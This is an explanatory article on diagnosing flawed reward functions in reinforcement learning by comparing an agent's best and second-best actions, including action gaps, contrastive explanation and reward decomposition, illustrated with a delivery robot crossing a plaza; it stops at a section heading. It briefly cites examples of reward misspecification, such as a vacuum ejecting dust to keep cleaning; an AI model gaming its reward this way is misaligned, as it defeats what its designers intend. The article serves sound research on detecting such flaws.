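# Using an agent's second-best actions to diagnose flaws in a reward function

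## What can an agent's second choice reveal about its reward function?

A reward function is the rule that scores what an artificial agent does. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, training searches for behaviour that earns as high a score as possible. Designers sometimes write the wrong rule, and the agent then scores well while behaving badly by their standards. People often first notice the problem when the agent makes a single choice that somebody dislikes. Many trained agents hold a numerical estimate for every available action, so an investigator can identify the second-best action and see how far behind it came. Comparing it with the action the agent took can help to show whether the fault lies with the reward function, the training or the person who objects, or whether nothing is wrong.

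### How an agent ranks its actions

At each time step the agent is in some *state* (for a robot, roughly where it is, what its sensors detect and how full its battery is). It takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and enters a new state. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Sutton and Barto stress in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook, that the agent's goal is to maximize total reward over the long run. In one of their examples, a robot collects empty cans and gets a reward of 1 for each. It finds more cans by searching than by waiting, but searching drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot and it gets a reward of −3. Whether it should search therefore depends on what is likely to happen later.

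Designers often make distant rewards count for less than near ones, by means of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The quantity that the agent tries to maximise is then the *return*, which Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, define as

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after the next one adds only about 0.35.

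The *action value*, or Q-value, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, devotes a chapter to methods that learn such values and act on them. The best action in a state is the one with the highest action value. The one with the next highest is the *second-best action*, or runner-up, and the difference between their values is the *action gap*. The runner-up's action value is therefore the expected return if the agent departs from its policy for one step and then resumes it.

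The gap between the values of the best and second-best actions is more informative than the values themselves. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a paper on when tool-using agents should act and when they should hold back, proves that adding the same constant to every action value in a state changes neither the choice nor any difference between actions. An agent can therefore be badly wrong about how well a job will go overall and still rank its options correctly. The paper also shows that if the true gap is larger than the maximum error in the estimated differences between actions, the agent will pick the action that is best under the written reward. The size of a gap means nothing on its own, though, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the gap by ten without changing the agent's behaviour.

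Most tasks have more than one aim, and a common way to handle this is to add the aims up. The reward is then a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n,$$

where each $r_i$ is a *reward component*, such as time or fuel, and each $w_i$ is its *reward weight*. Sutton and Barto describe a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it places and loses a little for every jerky movement. A richer case comes from *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025), which scores a vehicle's manoeuvres on lane changes, final speed, distance headway, the strongest force on the vehicle and whether the manoeuvre achieved its goal, with a vector of weights to combine them. Since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, the action value splits up in the same way: it is the weighted sum of *component values*,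 each of which is the part of the future return that comes from one component, before weighting.

### A robot and a plaza

Suppose a delivery robot has to get a parcel to the far side of a public plaza, and can either cut through or go around. Its reward function penalizes time, near-misses with pedestrians and energy use, with illustrative weights of 1, 3 and 0.5 respectively.

| Action | Time (weight 1) | Near-misses (weight 3) | Energy (weight 0.5) | Action value |
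|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the plaza | −10 | −2 | −4 | −18 |
| Go round | −16 | −0.5 | −5 | −20 |

The robot cuts through the plaza. If we simplify by counting each route as a single action, going round is the second-best action, and the action gap is 2. A shopkeeper on the plaza then complains that the robot should have gone round.

The last column alone does little to answer her question. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) point out in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that an action value measures how good an action is, but not how or why. They construct a small decision problem in which two first moves lead to different states but both have a value of exactly 2, so nobody could tell from the values which future the agent was heading for. They address this by recording the expected future states during training. Splitting the value by component, as the middle columns do, recovers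 different information that the total leaves out.

### Four explanations for one disliked choice

Watching the robot cross the plaza does not show what is wrong, or whether anything is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They treat a policy as the output of a *planner*, which is any procedure, competent or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because one such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. So a robot that cuts through plazas might be pursuing speed competently, or it might have a reward function that favours slowness and a planner that minimises reward.

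Simplicity apparently doesn't rule out the second reading. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that absurd pairings of planner and reward are among the simplest that fit the behaviour, and that flipping the sign of the reward and adjusting the planner to match gives a pairing about as simple as the sensible one. Choosing between them requires what they call a normative assumption, an assumption about the agent's goals or reasoning that cannot be inferred from observation.

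They were writing about how to infer human preferences from human behaviour. The robot's designer is in a better position, since she has the written reward function and can look up the action values. But she still has to find out whether training found the policy that the written reward favours, and whether the written reward matches what she wants. The shopkeeper's complaint raises a third question, because it is human behaviour too and may come from what the shopkeeper cares about or from a false belief about what happens on the plaza.

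This leaves four possible diagnoses. The first is that the reward function is wrong, or *reward misspecification*. Sutton and Barto warn that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", and observe that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might do so and lose the game. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so it can keep cleaning. The robot's reward function could have a wrong weight. If near-misses deserved a weight of 5 instead of 3, the totals would be −22 for cutting through and −21 for going round, and the robot would go round. The reward function could also have a *missing component*. Perhaps people eat lunch on the plaza and hate having a machine weave between the benches. The designer would care about that if she knew, but none of the three terms measures it.

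Alternatively, the robot made a *legitimate trade-off*. The designer sees in the table that the short way saves six units of time but adds one and a half units of near-misses, and decides that she would make the same choice. The shopkeeper is right that the near-misses happen, but the designer accepts them in exchange for the time saved.

Another possible cause is *learning failure*, where the behaviour is bad even by the written reward because training did not find the best policy. The figures in the table are the robot's own estimates, and if it seldom tried the long way during training, its −16 for time may be too pessimistic. If the true figure were −13, going round would total −17, and the robot should have chosen it. From the outside, this can look exactly like misspecification. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, produces the same pit-seeking behaviour in a toy grid world, once through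 poor exploration and once through a bad reward, and needs the optimal policy to tell the two apart.

Finally, the objection may be mistaken. The shopkeeper may think the plaza is packed at three in the afternoon when it is nearly empty, or that the detour adds little time. In either case, the remedy is to give the shopkeeper better information rather than to change the robot.

More than one of these can be true at once, and a robot with a wrong weight may well have poor estimates too. It matters which ones are true because the remedies have little in common. If a designer responds to a learning failure by raising the weight on near-misses, she may keep the robot out of the plaza, but she will also have distorted a reward function that was fine, which will affect the robot's choices on every other street.

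### Why this rather than that?

The shopkeeper's complaint amounts to asking why the robot cut through *rather than* going round. Philosophers call an answer to such a question a *contrastive explanation*. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton notes that one event can call for different explanations depending on the contrast. Drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years. It may not explain why India rather than some other country has a famine, since the other country may have had a drought too. The government's failure to stock up on food may then be the better explanation. Lipton calls the event that did not happen the *foil*.

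An explanation of an event can show why it happened rather than one foil, but not why it happened rather than another. "It had a parcel to deliver" explains why the robot cut through the plaza rather than stay at the depot, but not why it cut through rather than go round, since both routes deliver the parcel. Lipton rejects the view that we can explain such a contrast by explaining the event and adding that the foil could not have happened as well, because any explanation of the event would then work equally well against every incompatible foil.

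The philosopher David Lewis had proposed explaining why an event occurred rather than its foil by citing a cause of the event that would not have been a cause of the foil. He explained that he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him. Lipton replies that if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain his choice. Lipton instead proposes looking for a difference between the two cases, a cause of the event with no counterpart on the side of the foil. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind the controlled experiment. For the robot, an explanation would leave out what the two routes have in common and cite their differences in time, near-misses and energy.

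Real cases nearly always involve several differences, and Lipton does not say what an explanation requires when they favour opposing choices. On the plaza, time and energy favour the short route, while near-misses favour the long one. Unlike the general account, an artificial agent's weighted reward function specifies how much of one difference offsets another. However, the designer chose those weights, and they may be what is in dispute.

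The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this literature to artificial intelligence. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) argues that people ask for explanations mostly when something surprises them, and that the foil is then what they expected. They often leave the foil unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean rather than leave it closed, or rather than turn on the air conditioning, and "because she was hot" answers only the first. Defaulting to "rather than not open it" doesn't solve the problem, because a full answer would have to list every cause. Somebody or something has to supply a foil. When the questioner does, Miller adds, she also shows which part of the system she does not understand, which helps anyone trying to work out whether her objection rests on a mistake.

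When nobody supplies a foil, the second-best action is a natural candidate. Miller cites Lipton's requirement that the event and the foil have a largely similar history, so that the differences stand out. Two actions available in the same state have the same history up to the moment of choice. They are also competing alternatives within a single process, which is one of the kinds of contrast that Miller distinguishes in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), where he restates these ideas in a formal theory of causation. Lipton says we would really like to compare a case with that very same case had it gone otherwise, but normally cannot. An agent's action values come close to providing this comparison, but only if training went well, because they are estimates.

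The stronger reason is specific to reward functions. The runner-up came closest to winning under the written reward, so it is the option that the smallest error in the totals could have put first. The robot's two routes are only two points apart, so if the designer doubts a weight, an error in it could easily change the choice. An alternative worth −60 would lose under almost any weights she would seriously consider. The drawback is that the runner-up may not be the alternative the objector had in mind. If the shopkeeper wanted the robot to wait until the lunch crowd had gone, a comparison with going round does not explain why it didn't wait.

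No established method is called second-best-action diagnosis, and its parts come from several lines of research. Explainable reinforcement learning, which Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) describe as a relatively recent field in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, takes the contrastive question from Miller. Gajcin and Dusparic divide the field's contrastive methods into those that compare outcomes and those that compare objectives. Multi-objective planning deals with agents whose aims conflict, such as a robot that has to tidy a room quickly without damaging anything delicate. Reward learning works in the opposite direction, inferring weights from choices. The vehicle study, for example, simulates the other actions a driver could have taken and compares them with the driver's choice to infer what the driver was maximising. Combining these approaches is still partly a proposal.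 *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), which concerns language models that explain other agents' actions, suggests making the explainer compare the chosen action with the next-best one and state the trade-off, but it also states that nobody has evaluated this yet.

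## Which alternative action should be examined, and in which situations?

The shopkeeper wanted the robot to go round the plaza, and going round happened to be its second-best action. Often the alternative a person has in mind will not be the agent's second-best action, so an investigator has to decide which alternative to compare with the agent's choice. Because a robot makes thousands of choices a day, the investigator also has to decide which ones to examine.

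The second-best action is a convenient default because nobody has to supply it. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, use it to make videos that show what an agent did side by side with what it could have done. An action or plan that the objector names addresses the objection more directly, but if it would score lower than the chosen action under any sensible weights, the comparison mostly tests the objector's beliefs. The worst action shows how much is at stake in a situation but reveals little about the weights, since nearly every reward function would rank driving into the fountain last. The alternative can also come from a second policy, such as one that a designer trains with a heavier penalty for near-misses. This shows what changing the disputed weight would do, but it requires training another agent.

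*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an altered one. Some build the altered sequence from a user's question, and others search for it with an evolutionary algorithm or dynamic programming. Five of the six compare the sequences by the rewards they earn.

### Turning a question into a rival policy

People often ask about a plan rather than a single action. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for answering such questions. In its example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. Each step carries a small penalty, forest tiles a slightly larger one, and traps and the monster large ones. A user asks why the agent goes up and then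 right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

The agent already has its learned action values, $Q_t$. The method adds a second set of values, $Q_I$, which favours only the actions in the user's question:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

In the example, "right" gets a bonus large enough to outrank the agent's own choice until the agent reaches the wall. After that, "up" gets the bonus. If "up" has a learned value of 10 and "right" has 7, "right" needs a bonus of more than 3. The agent then chooses from $Q_f$ as usual. The resulting behaviour is the *foil policy*, the agent's best attempt at the user's plan.

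The method learns $Q_I$ by simulation, using a model that predicts how each action changes the state. The bonus fades as the simulated agent moves away from the state $s_t$ where the question arose, in proportion to

$$w(s_i, s_t) = e^{-\left(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two states and $\sigma$ sets how far the user's plan extends. At a distance of $\sigma$ the weight is about 0.37, and at $3\sigma$ it is about 0.0001, so by then the agent is following its own policy again. The bonus also has its own discount factor. At zero, the agent follows the user's plan rigidly while it stays nearby. Near one, it may deviate if that creates more chances to follow the plan later. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer this to simply forcing the user's actions, because the simulated behaviour still comes from the agent's own way of choosing.

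The published formula for the bonus multiplies the weight by the foil action's immediate reward minus the learned action's. The result is negative whenever the foil action has the lower immediate reward, although the bonus is meant to make up for that shortfall. The formula also uses immediate rewards, whereas the foil action has to overcome a difference in long-run value. Anyone using the method should probably set the bonus from the learned action values instead.

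To compare consequences, the method then runs both policies from the same state for a fixed number of steps, taking the most likely transition each time. Since a list of coordinates would mean little to most users, classifiers translate the states and actions into concepts such as "next to a wall" and outcomes such as "in the forest" or "at the goal", which the designer can mark as good or bad. The explanation lists either what happens only under the agent's policy or the differences in both directions. If the agent's route goes through the forest and the user's route passes the monster, a two-way comparison would include both facts.

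This could help with diagnosing rewards, because the concepts need not match the reward components. If the designer of the delivery robot included a concept for people eating lunch, the comparison could reveal a difference that the reward function ignores. But somebody has to think of the concept first. Such a list also records whether something happens rather than how often, and following only the most likely transitions leaves out rare accidents.

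Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid. Some explained the next action and others the policy. Some contrasted the agent's behaviour only with the second-best action or policy, while others gave all the consequences. Participants picked the explanation that helped them more and then said which properties had mattered. They tended to prefer detailed explanations that covered the policy. The best next move in this grid was usually obvious, as the researchers note, so explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial. The study also measured preferences, and people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them spot a faulty reward.

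### Subtracting one expected future from another

Yau and colleagues, whose agents record expected future states during training, don't need to simulate the alternative afterwards. For each state and action, the agent keeps a *belief map* $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, which holds the discounted number of times it expects to visit each state and take each action from then on. To contrast the two leading actions, they subtract the runner-up's map from that of the best action, entry by entry:

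$$\Delta(s) = \mathbf{H}(s,\text{best}) - \mathbf{H}(s,\text{runner-up})$$

An entry in $\Delta(s)$ is positive where the best action leads to more frequent visits and negative where the runner-up does. The action value provably equals the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward. Multiplying the entries of $\Delta(s)$ by the same rewards and adding them up therefore gives the action gap, so $\Delta(s)$ shows which future visits the gap comes from.

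In a simulated taxi task, one comparison of the agent's best and second-best actions revealed two distinct routes that were equally good. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. In blackjack, when the agent held 17 against a dealer's 9, the difference between the two actions came mainly from the extra losses the agent expected if it drew another card.

The maps show what the agent learned to expect, which may differ from what would happen. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and it learned to overestimate its chance of going bust and stopped drawing too early. A simulation from the same hand would give the real odds, so a mismatch between the map and the simulation is a reason to suspect the training. The link between the maps and action values is exact only when the agent stores its values in a table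 and both maps and values start at zero. For deep networks, the link is approximate. The maps are easiest to read when there are few states.

### The one-step problem

An action value measures the expected return from taking the alternative for one step and then following the agent's normal policy. This didn't matter on the plaza as long as we counted each route as a single action, but it matters a great deal for real robots, which choose an action many times a minute.

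Suppose the delivery robot stands at the edge of the plaza and picks an action every second. Crossing is still worth −18 and going all the way round −20. Each second of delay subtracts 0.1 from the return, and there is no discounting.

| First action | What the robot does afterwards | Action value |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the plaza | Crosses | −18.0 |
| Wait for a second | Crosses | −18.1 |
| Start down the detour | Turns back and crosses | −18.2 |

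The second-best action is now to wait for one second. The detour that the shopkeeper asked about does not appear in the table, because after one second on the detour, turning back still gives a higher return than continuing. If an investigator tells her that the second-best action scored only 0.1 lower, she will probably think the decision was very close, but 0.1 is just the reward lost by waiting one second.

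Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, state the problem formally with an agent that is repeatedly offered cake. If it abstains, it gets nothing and faces the same choice again. If it eats, it gets a reward of 1, but half the time it ends up in a bad state for good, with a value of $-2(1+\epsilon)/\gamma$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The best policy is never to eat, which has a value of 0. The action value of eating is

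$$Q^*(\text{eat}) = 1 + \gamma\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2(1+\epsilon)}{\gamma}\right] = -\epsilon$$

So the action gap is $\epsilon$. This understates how bad the habit of eating is, because it measures only the loss from eating once and abstaining ever after. An agent that always eats when it can has a value of $-\epsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, which is about −0.18 rather than −0.1 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

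They respond by changing the learning rule. If an action leaves the agent in the same state, the new rule assumes the agent will repeat that action, which widens the gap in the cake problem to the larger figure. They prove that the rule preserves the best policy. Two agents trained on the same reward with different learning rules can therefore behave identically but have different action gaps.

The length of a time step also matters. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) shows that as steps get shorter, the values of all the actions in a state converge, because an action that lasts only an instant changes little. If our robot chose ten times a second, it would lose 0.01 by waiting for one step, instead of 0.1. Bellemare and colleagues also tested their rule on a simulated bicycle, where a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more and the second-best action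 changes the steering for only one step, a hundredth of a second.

One remedy is to commit the agent to the alternative for several steps. On the plaza, if an investigator forces the robot down the detour for less than ten seconds, it will turn back, and the total will be between −18 and −20. If she forces it for longer, finishing the detour will lose less reward than returning, and she will get the comparison she wanted, −18 against −20. But she usually won't know how long to force it. A rigid commitment could also push the robot into a pedestrian it would normally avoid, which would make the alternative look worse than it is. The fading bonus of van der Waa and colleagues is less rigid, since the agent can still respond to large penalties. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl in which the user proposes either one action or a sequence,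 after which the agent's policy takes over.

The other remedy is to choose the alternative by its outcome. The investigator generates several continuations, discards those that end in much the same way as the agent's first choice, and takes the best of the rest. Waiting and turning back both end with the robot crossing the plaza, so going round becomes the runner-up. Someone has to decide which outcomes count as different, and the agent's own values are an imperfect guide because two very different routes can have the same value. Amitai and colleagues did compare the values of the states reached a few steps later, after finding that their simulated cars tended to undo a single forced action.

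### When actions are continuous

A steering angle can take any value within a range. If the best angle is 10 degrees, then 10.1 degrees is nearly as good and 10.01 degrees is usually better still. Any other angle has a better one between it and the best, so there is no second-best action.

The simplest solution is to divide the range into a few discrete actions, but the gap then depends on how finely the designer divides it. An investigator can also require a minimum distance from the chosen action and find the best action beyond it. This works well if the values have two peaks, as when a car could pass an obstacle on either side. If there is only one peak, the result will lie on the edge of the excluded zone and mostly reflect the minimum distance she chose. A third option is to measure how strongly each reward component influences the chosen action, without using a second-best action.

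*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternative actions or policies that would have led to better outcomes. It builds on work by Tsirtsis and colleagues that searches for sequences differing from the original in at most a set number of actions. If the outcomes are judged by the written reward, though, finding a better alternative points to poor training or to bad luck in that episode. Finding a flaw in the reward requires judging the outcomes by another standard.

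### Choosing the situations

Most of an agent's decisions are dull, so researchers have devised scores to pick out those worth a person's time. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the difference between its best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

They give the example of a driver in a city. Missing a turn hardly matters if the next one takes about as long, but missing a motorway exit may cause a long delay. Their algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps the highest-scoring moments, along with some of what happened before and after each one. A variant compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, to avoid filling the summary with similar scenes.

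In a test of the summaries, 40 people watched clips of pairs of agents that play a version of Pac-Man. The agents in each pair had different amounts of training, and people chose which should play on their behalf. They picked the better player more often after watching summaries from the algorithm than after watching random clips or the first clips of a run. In a second experiment with 48 people, the variant helped further with the hardest pair. Both experiments tested whether people could judge how well an agent plays, and a skilled agent may still be pursuing the wrong reward.

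Later work uses other versions of the score. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) uses one that subtracts the second-highest action value instead of the lowest. *Why?* (2021), which presents a visual tool for inspecting agents, compares the best action with a random one. Two invented situations for the delivery robot show that the choice makes a difference.

| | Edge of the plaza | Cyclist ahead |
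|---|---|---|
| Best action | Cut through, −18 | Stop, −18 |
| Second-best action | Go round, −20 | Swerve, −58 |
| Worst action | Stay parked, −60 | Carry on, −60 |
| Best minus worst | 42 | 42 |
| Best minus second-best | 2 | 40 |
| Best minus average | 14.7 | 27.3 |

These situations are equally important by the original score, but a modest change to a weight would probably alter what the robot does only at the edge of the plaza. An investigator checking whether the weights are right would do better to look for states where a lot is at stake and the best two actions are close in value. One worried about accidents should also look at the cyclist.

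Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when there are many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one, and that a poor agent may fail to recognise the situations people find important, because the score uses the agent's own value estimates. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also criticises the relevance of the states the measure selects. In a small Pac-Man game, the highest-scoring states had Pac-Man right next to the food, where the right action is already obvious.

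Planning researchers use a similar idea when they have an explicit model of the task. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, call a state critical if the expected results of its best and worst actions differ by more than a chosen threshold. In their grid, a robot moves as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. At one square, going east leaves an expected distance of 5.667 to the destination and going south leaves 9.667, a difference of 4. With a threshold of zero, this square and four others of the grid's 25 are critical. The robot has only two moves at this square, so the worst action is also the second-best.

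In one study, 100 people rated explanations of routes on larger maps. Explaining only the critical states saved time compared with describing every move, but people rated their own understanding lower. So filtering has a drawback even when it works as intended, and someone trying to settle an objection may want to see the ordinary decisions too.

### Where two policies disagree

Another way to find revealing situations is to train two policies on different reward weights and see where they act differently. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with a simulated car that must merge into a lane occupied by another car. It can slow down and merge behind the other car, or speed up and merge in front. They trained a cautious policy with a weight of 0 on forward progress and others with weights of up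 to 4, keeping the remaining weights fixed.

Gajcin and colleagues' program runs one policy and stops whenever the other would act differently. It then follows each policy separately for up to ten steps, records where each ends up, and resumes the first policy. Some disagreements will arise because one policy is worse at driving, so the researchers apply three tests to exclude these. Both policies must have high average confidence in their choices. They must give similar estimates of the potential of the state where they disagree. And each must rate its own end state about as highly as the other rates its own. If one policy rates its end state much lower, the likely reason is a lack of ability.

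| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious policy | Disagreements that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The policy with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, as the cautious one did, while those with higher weights merged in front. As a check, the researchers compared pairs of competent policies with identical rewards, and competent policies with badly undertrained ones. Each comparison produced between about 1,800 and 3,000 disagreements, and none passed the tests. So disagreement alone is very weak evidence that rewards differ, since two agents with the same reward and the same amount of training can disagree in thousands of states.

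This suggests that a designer who doubts a weight could train a second policy with that weight changed and study where the two policies still disagree after filtering. However, the evidence comes from one simple driving task, and the researchers set the thresholds by hand. The confidence test also removes close decisions, where a small error in a weight is most likely to change what the agent does.

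### What the size of the gap suggests

A small action gap suggests that the decision was close under the written reward, and that a slightly different weight might have reversed it. It may also mean that the time steps are short, or that the runner-up is nearly the same as the chosen action. If the gap is smaller than the likely error in the agent's estimates, the agent may have ranked the two actions in the wrong order. Sometimes the options are about equally good, like the two taxi routes, so a perfect reward function should produce a tie.

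A large gap suggests that a small error in the weights would not have changed the choice. If the choice looks clearly wrong, the investigator should look for a bigger fault, such as a weight that is off by a large factor, a missing component or a badly mistaken estimate. But when the robot stops for the cyclist, the gap is large because the reward function is working as intended.

So neither a small gap nor a large one shows that the reward is wrong. The agent computes the gap from that same reward function, so anything the function leaves out has no effect on the gap. A designer can't even tell from a gap of 2 which weights matter. On the plaza, raising the weight on near-misses from 3 to 5 was enough to make the robot go around. If the two routes had involved the same number of near-misses and the gap had still been 2, no weight on near-misses would have changed its route.

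## How are the best and second-best actions compared term by term?

The designer can find out which weights matter on the plaza by comparing the two routes one reward component at a time, a method called *reward decomposition*. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used it to explain an agent's decisions, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) showed how to learn the numbers for each component correctly. Earlier researchers had split up rewards mainly to speed up learning.

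### Every component needs the same policy

In symbols, the action value is the weighted sum of its component values:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

The decomposition is exact. The components can be as complicated as the designer likes, so a near-miss penalty could rise steeply as the pedestrian gets closer. Because the weights are kept separate from the component values, a designer can also calculate the same policy's value under other weights without relearning anything, as *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out.

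Every term uses the same policy $\pi$, though. The time value and the near-miss value must both describe what happens when the robot follows that policy. If they described different policies, their sum would not be the action value of any policy the robot could follow.

Designers often have the components already, because they wrote the reward as a sum. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward adds up more than ten terms. If the code returns only the total, someone has to separate the terms. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to identify the components in the Python code and rewrite the function to return each one. No split is uniquely correct. An investigator will want terms that people understand, but those may not be the easiest for the agent to learn.

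### Three update rules

Suppose an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r_i$ for each component and arrives in state $s'$. It then adjusts its estimate for each component:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a')\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The bracket contains the reward that just arrived plus the current estimate of what will follow, which depends on the next action $a'$. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three algorithms that differ only in how they pick $a'$:

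- **drQ** (decomposed reward Q-learning) uses the action with the highest total, $\arg\max_{a}\sum_i w_i Q_i(s',a)$, for every component.
- **HRA** (hybrid reward architecture) uses the action that is best for the component in question, $\arg\max_{a} Q_i(s',a)$, so different components can assume different actions.
- **drSARSA** uses the action the agent really takes next, including the random moves it makes in order to explore.

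Suppose the delivery robot is about to reach a corner. A left turn is quick but crowded, with weighted values of −4 for time and −6 for near-misses. A right turn is slow but quiet, with −10 and −1. Left is the better choice overall, at −10 against −11. If the robot explores by choosing at random 10% of the time, the three rules give these estimates of what follows the corner, before discounting:

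| Rule | Assumed turn | Time | Near-misses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drQ | Left | −4 | −6 | −10 |
| HRA | Left for time, right for near-misses | −4 | −1 | −5 |
| drSARSA | Left 95% of the time | −4.3 | −5.75 | −10.05 |

HRA's −5 combines the speed of the left turn with the safety of the right one, but no route offers both. Its sum is never lower than the true optimum. The sum is too high whenever the components favour different actions, so HRA's numbers are least reliable in the cases an investigator most wants to examine.

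Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, knew that HRA's sum was not the true action value. They wanted values that a network could learn easily, and accepted a policy that was good but generally not optimal. Their agent scored above human level at Ms. Pac-Man. They also tried a version in which every component assumed that the agent would move at random after the current action. Those component values do add up correctly, since they all describe the same policy, and choosing actions by their sum worked better than HRA's usual rule in a fruit-collecting task. But they would be useless for explaining the agent's choices, because the agent doesn't move at random.

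The overestimates can also ruin the agent's behaviour. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent next to a wall with three pieces of fruit around it, each worth 1 and two steps away in a different direction. A step towards one piece is a step away from the other two, so its value under HRA's rule is $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it was and has a value of $3\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall forever. This happens because each component's value is calculated as if the agent will head for that component's fruit next, and the sum includes all three values even though the agent can head for only one piece at a time.

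With drSARSA, all the components describe the same policy, the one the agent followed while exploring. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had shown that this kind of update leads to good overall behaviour, while optimising each component separately does not. But designers usually switch exploration off after training, and the component values then describe a policy the agent no longer follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing exploration during training doesn't solve this. An explanation also needs accurate values for actions the agent does not prefer, such as the second-best, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

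Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore favour drQ, which they adapted from an algorithm for teams of agents. It learns about the policy without exploration even while the agent explores freely. They prove that its component values converge to those of the optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The usual proof for Q-learning doesn't cover the individual components, because early in training the action with the highest total value keeps changing, and every component's target changes with it. They show that these changes stop after finitely many updates.

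The proof assumes that the agent stores its values in a table. The version for neural networks, drDQN, uses the same rule without the guarantee. The reported values can also depend on how the agent breaks exact ties. If the left and right turns had the same total, there would be two optimal policies with very different time and near-miss values. Other researchers reached much the same rule in different ways. Laroche and colleagues proposed an "empathic" method in which every component evaluates the combined agent's policy, and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes a method called RD² that also picks the next action by the sum.

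### The reward difference explanation

With the component values in hand, the comparison itself is a subtraction. Erwig and colleagues call the result a *reward difference explanation*, or RDX. For actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ it contains one number per component, which with explicit weights is

$$\Delta_i(s,a_1,a_2) = w_i\big[Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2)\big]$$

A positive number is a reason for $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason for $a_2$. If $a_1$ is the best action and $a_2$ the runner-up, the numbers add up to the action gap. On the plaza they are:

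| | Time | Near-misses | Energy | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through minus go round | +6 | −4.5 | +0.5 | +2 |

We can now tell the shopkeeper that the robot cut through because doing so saves six points of time and half a point of energy, which together outweigh four and a half points of extra near-misses.

Software usually draws these numbers as a bar chart, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) studied how non-experts use such charts. Real agents can produce lopsided charts. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, where an agent moved left instead of moving left and firing. The gopher component was 0.396 higher for moving left alone, while the ground component was only 0.047 lower.

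### Shortening the list

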